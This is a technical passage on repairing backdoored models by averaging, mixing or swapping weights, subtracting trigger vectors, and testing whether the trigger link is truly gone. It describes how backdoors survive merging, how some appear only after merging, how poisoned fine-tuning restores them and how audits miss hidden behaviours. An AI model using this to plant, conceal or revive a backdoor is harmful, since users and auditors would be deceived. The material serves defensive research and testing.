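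### Why averaging dilutes a backdoor

Suppose $n$ models descend from a pretrained model with weights $\theta_0$. All of them learned the same task, which changed their weights by $s$. One of them also has a backdoor, which changed its weights by a further $b$. The average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl[(\theta_0+s+b)+(n-1)(\theta_0+s)\bigr]=\theta_0+s+\frac{b}{n}.$$

Averaging the weights of $n$ models, one of them backdoored, keeps the full change from the shared task but shrinks the backdoor's change to $1/n$ of its size. For example, take a weight that starts at 0.50. Learning to judge film reviews raises it to 0.60 in four models, and poisoning raises it further to 0.80 in one of them. The average is 0.65, which keeps the whole 0.10 from the task but only 0.05 of the 0.20 from the poison.

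The attack success rate need not fall in the same proportion, because a classifier picks the label with the highest logit. Suppose a clean model's logit for "negative" is 4 higher than its logit for "positive" on some review, and the backdoor shifts the difference by 10 towards "positive" when the trigger is present. If this shift shrinks in proportion to the weights, the probability of "positive" is 99.8% in the backdoored model, 73% after averaging two models, 34% after three and 18% after four. The classifier therefore still picks the attacker's label after two models are averaged, but picks the correct one after three or four.

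In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a clean CLIP model from those of a backdoored one, then added increasing multiples of the difference to the clean model. As the multiple grew, the attack success rate rose sharply, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

### Mixing in the pretrained weights

Nearly every fine-tuned model can be merged with the pretrained model it came from. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) kept a random share $\rho$ of the backdoored model's weights and reset the rest to their pretrained values. On average, this shrinks each weight's change since pretraining to $\rho$ times its size. For one backdoor with a word trigger, the best share was about 0.2, which shrinks the changes as much as averaging the backdoored model with four copies of the pretrained one.

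Mixing in the pretrained model weakens both the backdoor and the skill of judging reviews, because the pretrained model has neither. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the mixed model on 64 clean examples. They also reset the embeddings of the 200 words whose embeddings had moved furthest relative to word frequency, because the 64 examples might not include the trigger word.

In tests on seven backdoors in BERT models that classify film reviews, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 16.6% and clean accuracy from 91.7% to 89.5%. Plain fine-tuning on the same 64 examples left every backdoor with a 100% success rate. Training the pretrained BERT on those examples alone reached only 76.1% accuracy, so the mixed model kept much of what the suspect model had learned.

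Fine-mixing did worse on harder tasks, where 64 clean examples restored less of the skill. In a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, one backdoor still worked 88.7% of the time after the repair, even though accuracy had fallen from 89.7% to 82.4%. With 512 clean examples, that rate fell to 37.8%.

### Averaging models that know the same task

If the other models can already do the task, the defender doesn't have to restore that ability. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) planted five backdoors in separate BERT models by poisoning 20% of a set of film reviews. All five had the same target label, "negative", but different triggers. The table gives each trigger's attack success rate in per cent.

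| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | Five backdoored and one clean model averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence pattern | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
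| Words typical of the label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging five backdoored models worked much better than averaging one of them with a clean model. The defender can therefore use untrustworthy models, as long as their backdoors differ. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 93%. The last column shows how often the altered text misleads even a clean model.

The partners can be trained on different datasets. When Arora and colleagues averaged the model with the rare-word backdoor with a clean model trained on IMDb film reviews, the attack still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding a model trained on Yelp reviews reduced this to 53.8%, and adding one trained on Amazon reviews reduced it further to 13.1%. The choice of partner matters as well as the number. With a single partner, the inserted-sentence attack worked 99.4% of the time if the partner was the IMDb model but only 23.9%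 if it was the Amazon model.

The amount of training matters too. Averaging a clean model trained for three epochs with a backdoored model trained for nine left an attack success rate of 67.3%. Longer training probably moves the weights further, so the half of the backdoor's change that remains after averaging may still be large.

Arora and colleagues also tested merging on a language model backdoored to produce a fixed malicious string. Averaging it with a clean model cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%, but the merged model scored lower than the clean one on all four benchmarks of general ability, including 55.5% against 61.8% on a word-prediction test. A defender who knew which model was clean would have done better to use it alone. The case for merging is stronger when the defender trusts none of the available models, or when the suspect model adds something the others lack.

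### Swapping modules instead of averaging them

Averaging only two models leaves half of the backdoor's change in place. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead build the new model from whole weight matrices, each taken from one of the two models.

A network with two layers and no other processing shows the difference. Let $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ be its pretrained matrices, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ the changes that carry the backdoor. Leaving out the product of the two changes, which is small, the backdoor contributes

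$$\mathbf{B}=\mathbf{W}_2\Delta_1+\Delta_2\mathbf{W}_1.$$

Averaging the backdoored model with an unchanged one leaves $\mathbf{B}/2$. Swapping one layer gives two possible models, one with $\mathbf{W}_2\Delta_1$ and the other with $\Delta_2\mathbf{W}_1$. These terms add up to $\mathbf{B}$, so swapping splits the backdoor between the two models. Swapping helps the defender if the backdoor needs both parts to work, or if one model contains little of it and the defender can tell which.

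For a transformer, the researchers search for an arrangement in which neighbouring matrices mostly come from different models. They then use 20 to 50 clean examples per class to guess the attacker's label, and choose the candidate model whose internal representations least resemble those for that label.

They compared this method with averaging by merging one backdoored and one clean RoBERTa classifier. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. Every backdoor had worked at least 96% of the time before merging. Clean accuracy was almost the same for both methods.

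| Trigger | Reviews, averaging | Reviews, swapping | News, averaging | News, swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 39.3 | 12.2 | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| Inserted sentence | 5.5 | 4.1 | 56.6 | 16.6 |
| Synonyms | 43.3 | 39.0 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| Sentence pattern | 24.9 | 25.5 | 36.4 | 48.0 |

Swapping was clearly better than averaging against triggers that were inserted words or sentences. It made little difference against synonym triggers, and it was worse against sentence-pattern triggers in the news data. The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers merged three models with different backdoors. Across four such combinations, the average attack success rate ranged from 9% to 21% with averaging and from 9% to 18% with swapping. All these tests used classifiers, and Li, Arora and colleagues expect backdoors in models that write free text to work differently.

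### Merging and subtracting a trigger vector

Averaging is closely related to TBAR, the method in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* that subtracts a trigger vector. If $\theta$ are the suspect model's weights and $m$ is the average of the other $n-1$ models, merging gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\theta+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)m=\theta-\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)(\theta-m).$$

So merging also subtracts a vector, but that vector contains everything that distinguishes the suspect model from the others, including its useful skills. TBAR uses triggered examples to estimate only the part that carries the backdoor. With a good estimate, it can remove nearly all of that part, whereas averaging $n$ models always leaves $1/n$ of it. Merging doesn't require the trigger but, unlike TBAR, it does require other models.

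Pawlak and colleagues propose a way to protect a merged model without knowing the trigger or having triggered examples from the attacker. The defender plants a backdoor with a white square as its trigger, calculates the backdoor's vector and subtracts it. Pawlak and colleagues report that this works against unknown attacks on image models, but later tests in *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) were much less favourable. Against BadMerging, an attack designed for merged models, the method left an average attack success rate of 64.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about 21%.

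### When merging fails

Averaging works only if the backdoor is rare among the models. If $k$ of $n$ models contain the same backdoor change, the average keeps $k/n$ of it. Li, Arora and colleagues merged four film-review models, two with a rare-word backdoor and two with an inserted-sentence backdoor. After averaging, the rare words still triggered the backdoor 56.3% of the time, the same rate as when merging only one model of each kind. Swapping modules reduced this rate to 32.0%.

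When every model descends from the same poisoned pretrained model, $k$ equals $n$ and averaging may remove nothing. For example, the French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models were added during pretraining, so averaging several fine-tuned versions of Gaperon would probably leave them in place. Fine-mixing could restore a backdoor that later training had weakened, because it copies weights back from the pretrained model.

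Merging can fail to remove a backdoor even if the original pretrained model was clean. Pawlak and colleagues found that triggers that exploit a weakness in the pretrained model are hard to dilute by merging, because every model descended from it inherits the weakness.

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive merging or to appear only afterwards. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a model that refused harmful requests until it was merged with others. The attack worked across several model architectures and merging techniques. Testing each model before merging would miss such a backdoor, so the defender has to test the merged model as well. *RogueMerge* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an attacker's model on clean data before merging also gave limited protection.

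Merging that removes a backdoor can also remove the skill the model was chosen for. Suppose a defender downloads a model because it is good at writing legal contracts, then averages its weights with those of three general chat models. The merged model keeps only a quarter of the change that created the backdoor, but also only a quarter of the change that made the model good at contracts. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend merging with models that do the same task.

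Merging a backdoored model with models trained for other tasks can also spread the backdoor's effects. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, a BadMerging trigger changed predictions on tasks that the attacker had not targeted. The average attack success rate on those tasks rose from 55.6% in the individual models to 69.6% after merging.

Suitable models to merge with may be hard to find, since they need the same architecture, ancestor and task as the backdoored model. Popular models do have many derivatives. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged derivatives of one Qwen2.5 chat model. But models built from other derivatives can share a poisoned parent, so a set of ten downloaded models may contain far fewer independent ones.

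### What each repair requires

The table compares the main repairs, using the amounts of data and computation from the experiments described so far. Larger models would need more computation.

| Repair | Trigger | Data | Other models | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning by overwriting | Known or well estimated | 100 to 10,000 prompts with good answers | None | A short training run |
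| Unlearning by subtracting a trigger vector | Known or well estimated | About 1,500 to 2,000 triggered examples | None | A short training run and a search for the right strength |
| Unlearning through a stand-in | Unknown, but the defender must guess the attacker's aim | A few hundred prompts | None | Under nine minutes on one graphics processor |
| Clean fine-tuning | Unknown | 100 or more examples, covering every kind of work the model does | None | A short training run |
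| Fine-mixing | Unknown | 64 clean examples, more for hard tasks | Clean pretrained weights | A short training run for each share of weights tried |
| Averaging | Unknown | None | Preferably three or more that know the task and do not share the backdoor | About ten seconds for two classifiers |
| Swapping modules | Unknown | 20 to 50 clean examples per class | At least one that knows the task | A 2.6-hour search once per architecture, then about a minute |

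## Testing that the link is gone and the rest is intact

None of these repairs is guaranteed to work, so a defender has to test the repaired model with and without the trigger. All the tests need prompts that neither the attacker's training nor the repair used, because a model can learn the right answers to the repair examples and still respond to the trigger in other prompts.

### Judging the whole answer

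When the target behaviour is a fixed sentence, researchers usually calculate the attack success rate by searching each answer for that exact sentence. This misses answers that do the same thing in slightly different words. In May 2026, a LessWrong post measured the size of this problem by repeating two of Yu and colleagues' experiments. One disabled the attention heads behind a backdoor, and the other subtracted a backdoor vector from the activations. In both of the post's models, "Current year: 2024" triggered a fixed refusal beginning "I am sorry". A language model sorted the answers into good, wrong, refused and strange, where "strange" meant an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or small mistakes.

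In Llama 2, disabling 32 heads reduced the measured attack success rate from 99.6% to 65.2% on 256 fresh prompts. But 58 of the answers were refusals that began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", so the exact search missed them and they were counted as successful repairs. When every kind of refusal was counted as a successful attack, the rate was still about 99%.

Subtracting the backdoor vector at layer 20 looked much better, with an attack success rate below 5%. Yet 69.5% of the answers were a single sentence, "Sorry. I can not help with that." The post therefore proposes a behavioural attack success rate (BASR), which counts good answers instead of bad ones:

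$$\text{BASR}=1-\frac{G_{\text{triggered}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Here $G_{\text{triggered}}$ is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share the model would give without the backdoor's interference. Dividing by the expected share means that the measure doesn't blame the backdoor for mistakes the model makes anyway. For Llama 2, the two shares were 30.47% and 65.63%, so

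$$\text{BASR}=1-\frac{0.3047}{0.6563}\approx 53.6\%.$$

This figure comes from layer 11, where subtracting the vector produced the most good answers. Layer 20 had the lowest attack success rate but produced only about a tenth as many good answers, which puts its BASR at roughly 95%. A defender who chose the layer by attack success rate would therefore have picked an edit that restored almost none of the good answers. In Qwen2.5, the best layer gave 20.70% good answers against an expected 73.83%, for a BASR of 72.0%, although judged by attack success rate the vector appeared to have removed 75% of the backdoor.

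BASR can't detect a backdoor that replaces one wrong answer with another. With 256 prompts, chance could also move the Llama figure by nearly ten percentage points in either direction. BASR also depends on a language model to grade the answers. The post's author labelled 280 answers by hand and disagreed with the model on 24. On review, the model had been wrong in 13 of those cases and the author in 11, so the model was about as reliable as the author.

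A measured success rate of zero can also mislead. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about $3/n$. With 200 prompts, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. That might be tolerable for a backdoor that produces an insult, but one that leaks a secret key only has to succeed once, so the defender should test for it with thousands of prompts.

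### Separating a shifted trigger from a surviving one

In a classifier, every answer has a correct label, so the defender can work out what kind of failure remains. Researchers often call a classifier's attack success rate the label flip rate. It covers only triggered texts whose correct label differs from the attacker's, and gives the share that the model moves to the attacker's label. Triggered accuracy covers texts of every class. Let $F$ be the label flip rate, $A$ the triggered accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. If the classes are equally common, the share of all triggered texts that receive a wrong label other than the attacker's is

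$$1-A-\frac{K-1}{K}F.$$

A large value suggests trigger shifting, the failure that gradient ascent tends to cause. The table gives this value for two results from Chapagain and colleagues, where the trigger was a sentence pattern. All figures are percentages of triggered texts.

| Repair | All errors | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Errors of a cleanly retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
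| Negative preference optimisation, Llama 2, film reviews | 33.1 | 3.0 | 30.1 | 21.0 |
| TICU, Mistral, news headlines | 53.2 | 51.8 | 1.4 | 21.5 |

On the film reviews, the repair broke the original link but left many errors of the opposite kind. On the headlines, the model still gave the attacker's label in nearly every error, so the original backdoor had survived. A defender could try overwriting with correct labels in the first case, but checking whether the estimated trigger was right would make more sense in the second.

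A defender who can't retrain could approximate the last column by rewriting the same texts in another unusual pattern and measuring how much accuracy falls. This would show roughly how much of the loss comes from awkward wording in general.

Chat models have no fixed set of labels, so the nearest equivalent is to compare the repaired model's output on $\tau(x)$ with the old model's output on $x$, either by having a grader read the two answers side by side or by calculating the KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities. If BadMagic no longer produces an insult but halves the length of every answer, comparing the answers would reveal a change that searching for the insult would miss.

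### Trying triggers that are almost right

The model may learn to ignore only the exact string used in the repair, but backdoors also respond to fragments of their triggers. The backdoored models in the LessWrong post also reacted to text related in meaning to the trigger, but the post does not establish how the repairs affect those reactions.

The defender can test this by writing variants of the trigger. For "Current year: 2024", they might include "It is now 2024", the same words in French, a different year, half of the phrase, and the whole phrase in the middle of a prompt instead of at the start. The defender should run the variants on the backdoored model first, because a variant that never worked there can't show that the repair succeeded. The defender should also keep some working variants out of the repair data. Otherwise the test measures only whether the model learned the examples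 it saw.

Research on removing facts from models shows the same weakness in standard tests. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which such tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts suggested that it had not. The same problem applies directly to backdoors whose trigger has a meaning, such as a year or a topic. If the trigger is a random string, varying its spelling and position probably matters more than rewording the prompt.

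### Checking prompts without the trigger

The defender should measure accidental triggering, which is how often the target behaviour appears on ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger. Comparing this rate with the attack success rate shows whether the trigger still makes a difference. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for the models that Kim and colleagues repaired with NEEDLE, their weight-editing method.

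| Target behaviour | Trigger | Gemma, with trigger | Gemma, without | Qwen, with trigger | Qwen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Insult | Year prefix | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Stock refusal | BadMagic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Stock refusal | Year prefix | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Secret key in code | BadMagic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Secret key in code | Year prefix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

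For the insult backdoors, the repaired models insulted users no more often with the trigger than without it, so the link seems to be gone, even though the attack success rate alone makes the removal look slightly incomplete. However, the models still answered 2% to 3% of ordinary prompts with an insult, which most companies would find unacceptable in a chat product. Overwriting left this rate at 1% or less. The trigger still works for Qwen's refusal backdoors, where refusal rates were 10 and 15 points higher with it than without it.

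The next step is to test whether the model has kept its abilities. Kim and colleagues used standard benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction following, and added coding tests for the code backdoor. The LessWrong post shows why the tests should also include free-form answers. Qwen2.5's ordinary answers began to get worse when the author had disabled only two attention heads and the backdoor still worked 99.2% of the time. The backdoor's success rate didn't fall noticeably until the author had disabled four heads. Both models also began to refuse some harmless requests, which a multiple-choice benchmark could miss if it is scored from the probabilities of the options.

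A safety test needs both harmful and harmless requests. The usual measure is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, but a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense would also get a perfect score. The defender should therefore add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, and check that the model still answers them.

KL divergence can reveal changes that no benchmark happens to cover. Kim and colleagues calculate it along responses to ordinary prompts. For one response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the average is

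$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\bigr),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. To get a feel for the numbers, suppose only two tokens are possible at some position and the old model gives the first a probability of 90%. If the repair lowers that to 81%, the divergence is about 0.03, which was NEEDLE's average in Gemma. A divergence of 0.5, the average for overwriting, corresponds to a fall to about 42%, so the model would now usually choose the other token.

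An average can hide a large change in a few places, so it is worth reading the responses with the highest divergence.

### Finding out whether the link is gone or only blocked

A model can pass all these tests while most of the backdoor's mechanism remains inside it. The clearest evidence that repairs can leave a mechanism in place comes from research on removing facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. According to the news site Infobae, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

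The standard test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, which the models answered by picking a letter. Some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers. This measure is much more sensitive, because a model can pick the wrong letter and still assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer.

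Two mechanisms seem to account for the low scores. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weakly active on other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap point out that this resembles a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger and confusion as the target behaviour. Models repaired with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and two other methods instead appear to calculate the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end.

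凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, returning a few dozen of them to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. According to Infobae, restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. For two of the methods, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

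A model repaired to remove a backdoor is supposed to keep the ability behind the target behaviour, so finding that ability inside the model doesn't mean the repair failed. The repair has failed if the trigger still activates it. The warning about outputs does apply to backdoors, especially since defenders use gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation on them too. Huang and colleagues similarly found that an agent's middle layers still promoted words from a removed backdoor.

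A defender can adapt Shone and Dunlap's more sensitive measure by calculating how much the trigger raises the probability of the target response after the repair:

$$\log\frac{p_{\theta'}(\hat{y}\mid\tau(x))}{p_{\theta'}(\hat{y}\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the repaired model gives the insult a probability of one in a billion on ordinary prompts and one in a hundred thousand when BadMagic is present. A test of 200 prompts would almost certainly not produce the insult, but the trigger still makes it ten thousand times more likely. A ratio near one between the two probabilities would be much better evidence that the link is gone than the insult's absence from the test.

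Removing a direction can serve as a second check. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* applied a probe proposed by Arditi and Chughtai to Llama 3 models that had unlearned hazardous biology. The probe takes the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on the same prompts, then removes that direction from the unlearned model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, compared with 73.2% for the original model.

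| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After removing the direction | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 57 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 61 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.6 | 56.4 | 64 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 19 |

According to the post, the result for negative preference optimisation is hard to interpret because the resulting model writes incoherent text. Even so, the wide range of results suggests that some methods leave much more behind than others.

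The same probe would suit backdoors well, since the defender has both the backdoored and the repaired model. The defender would calculate the difference between the two models on triggered prompts, remove it and see whether the target behaviour returns. If it does, the repair has blocked the backdoor mechanism but left it otherwise intact. An outsider who can only send prompts couldn't use this method to restore the behaviour, so such a result is less alarming for a model behind a company's own interface than for one whose weights anyone can download.

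The result of any internal test depends on which directions in the activations it measures. Kim and colleagues plotted activations from the late layers of a Gemma model and found that triggered and untriggered responses formed separate groups before NEEDLE but were indistinguishable afterwards. But one axis of the plot is the backdoor direction, and NEEDLE had stopped the edited layers from writing along it, so the overlap shows that the edit worked as designed. A trace of the trigger in some other direction might not appear on the plot. A better check would train a small classifier on the full activations to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier could succeed even if the link is gone, because a model may represent an odd word like BadMagic without acting on it.

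### Trying to bring the backdoor back

Fine-tuning the repaired model is the most practical test of what remains of the backdoor, because many users will fine-tune the model anyway. A 2024 study by Rui Min and colleagues of the "superficial safety" of backdoor defences found that models repaired with existing methods quickly relearned their backdoors when the fine-tuning data included a very small number of poisoned examples. The researchers attribute this to the repaired weights staying too close to those of the backdoored model.

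If that explanation is right, the small weight changes that help preserve ordinary behaviour may also make a repair easy to reverse. TICU's loss includes a term for preserving that behaviour. NEEDLE's low KL divergence makes it a good candidate for a relearning test, but Kim and colleagues did not report one.

Tests on unlearned facts gave similar results. Deeb and Roger let an attacker fine-tune a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested the model on other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from several such studies that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

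A model can recover unlearned material without being trained on it again. When researchers fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers only on the pictures they were meant to retain, accuracy on the "forgotten" pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at about 50%, so learning from the retained pictures alone can't explain the recovery.

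There is less reason to expect clean fine-tuning to revive a removed backdoor than a forgotten fact, because ordinary text has little in common with a link such as "BadMagic leads to an insult". If a model has forgotten pictures of aeroplanes, correct pictures of aeroplanes have much more in common with what it lost. Clean fine-tuning also usually weakens backdoors or leaves them unchanged. Testers can still check for revival easily by fine-tuning a copy of the model on its intended task and repeating the tests with triggered prompts.

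To test relearning with poisoned data, the defender needs a control, because any model will learn a backdoor from enough examples. The defender could fine-tune the repaired model and a similar model that never had the backdoor on the same small numbers of poisoned examples, perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 50, and compare the results. If both models need about the same number to learn the backdoor, little of the old link is left. If the repaired model needs only five, an attacker could restore the backdoor with far fewer poisoned examples than it took to plant it.

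Deeb and Roger's design can make this test stricter. The defender could retrain the link on cooking questions alone, then try the trigger on questions about law or programming. If the insult returns on those questions faster than in the control model, the fine-tuning has probably reconnected an old mechanism instead of building a new one.

Their results also suggest that tests on information learned during fine-tuning may overestimate how robust unlearning is, compared with tests on information from pretraining. Most of the backdoors in this literature come from fine-tuning. A repair that resists relearning in those models might do worse on a backdoor planted during pretraining, such as the language switches in the Gaperon models.

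A relearning test is useful even to a company that never lets outsiders fine-tune its model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with 11 attacks meant to draw out suppressed abilities. These included attacks on the prompt and attacks that alter the model itself. The success of some model-altering attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. The paper recommends few-shot fine-tuning as a conservative way to estimate how well a model will resist new prompts. But the unlearned subject was hazardous biology, and nobody has shown that the correlation holds for triggers.

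### Why passing every test is not proof

The defender also has to trust the repair itself, since researchers reported in October 2025 that attackers can poison unlearning procedures.

A repair made in good faith can pass every test and still leave another backdoor in place. Suppose the defender tests a finite set of prompts and finds nothing wrong. A second model could give the same outputs on all of those prompts and still leak a password after a phrase that appears in none of them. The defender couldn't tell from the test results which of the two models they have.

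Random testing gives a useful upper bound on how often the model misbehaves on similar prompts. If one ordinary prompt in a million contained an unknown trigger, a defender would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including it. But the attacker chooses the trigger and can pick a phrase that ordinary users never type, so the defender may miss it no matter how many ordinary prompts they test.

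*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* adds that ordinary tests are bad at finding the backdoors that reach users, which are the ones worth worrying about. If a backdoor damaged the model's abilities or made its ordinary behaviour strange, the model would fail a regular audit and nobody would deploy it.

Looking inside the model avoids the need to guess the right prompt. Shone and Dunlap built an audit with 68 small LoRA corrections, 58 of which contained a hidden behaviour. One made a model talk about Israeli food only when the date was in 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools. According to 凤凰网, it identified the hidden behaviour correctly in 40% of audits when it saw only outputs. This rose to 61% when the auditor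 could also push the model further along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed it, and to 75% when the auditor also had readings from individual neurons. With the neuron readings, it identified the Israeli food behaviour all three times.

Even the best set of tools missed a quarter of the time, and the researchers knew in advance what was hidden in each model, which a defender would not. The method also needs a clean original model for comparison.
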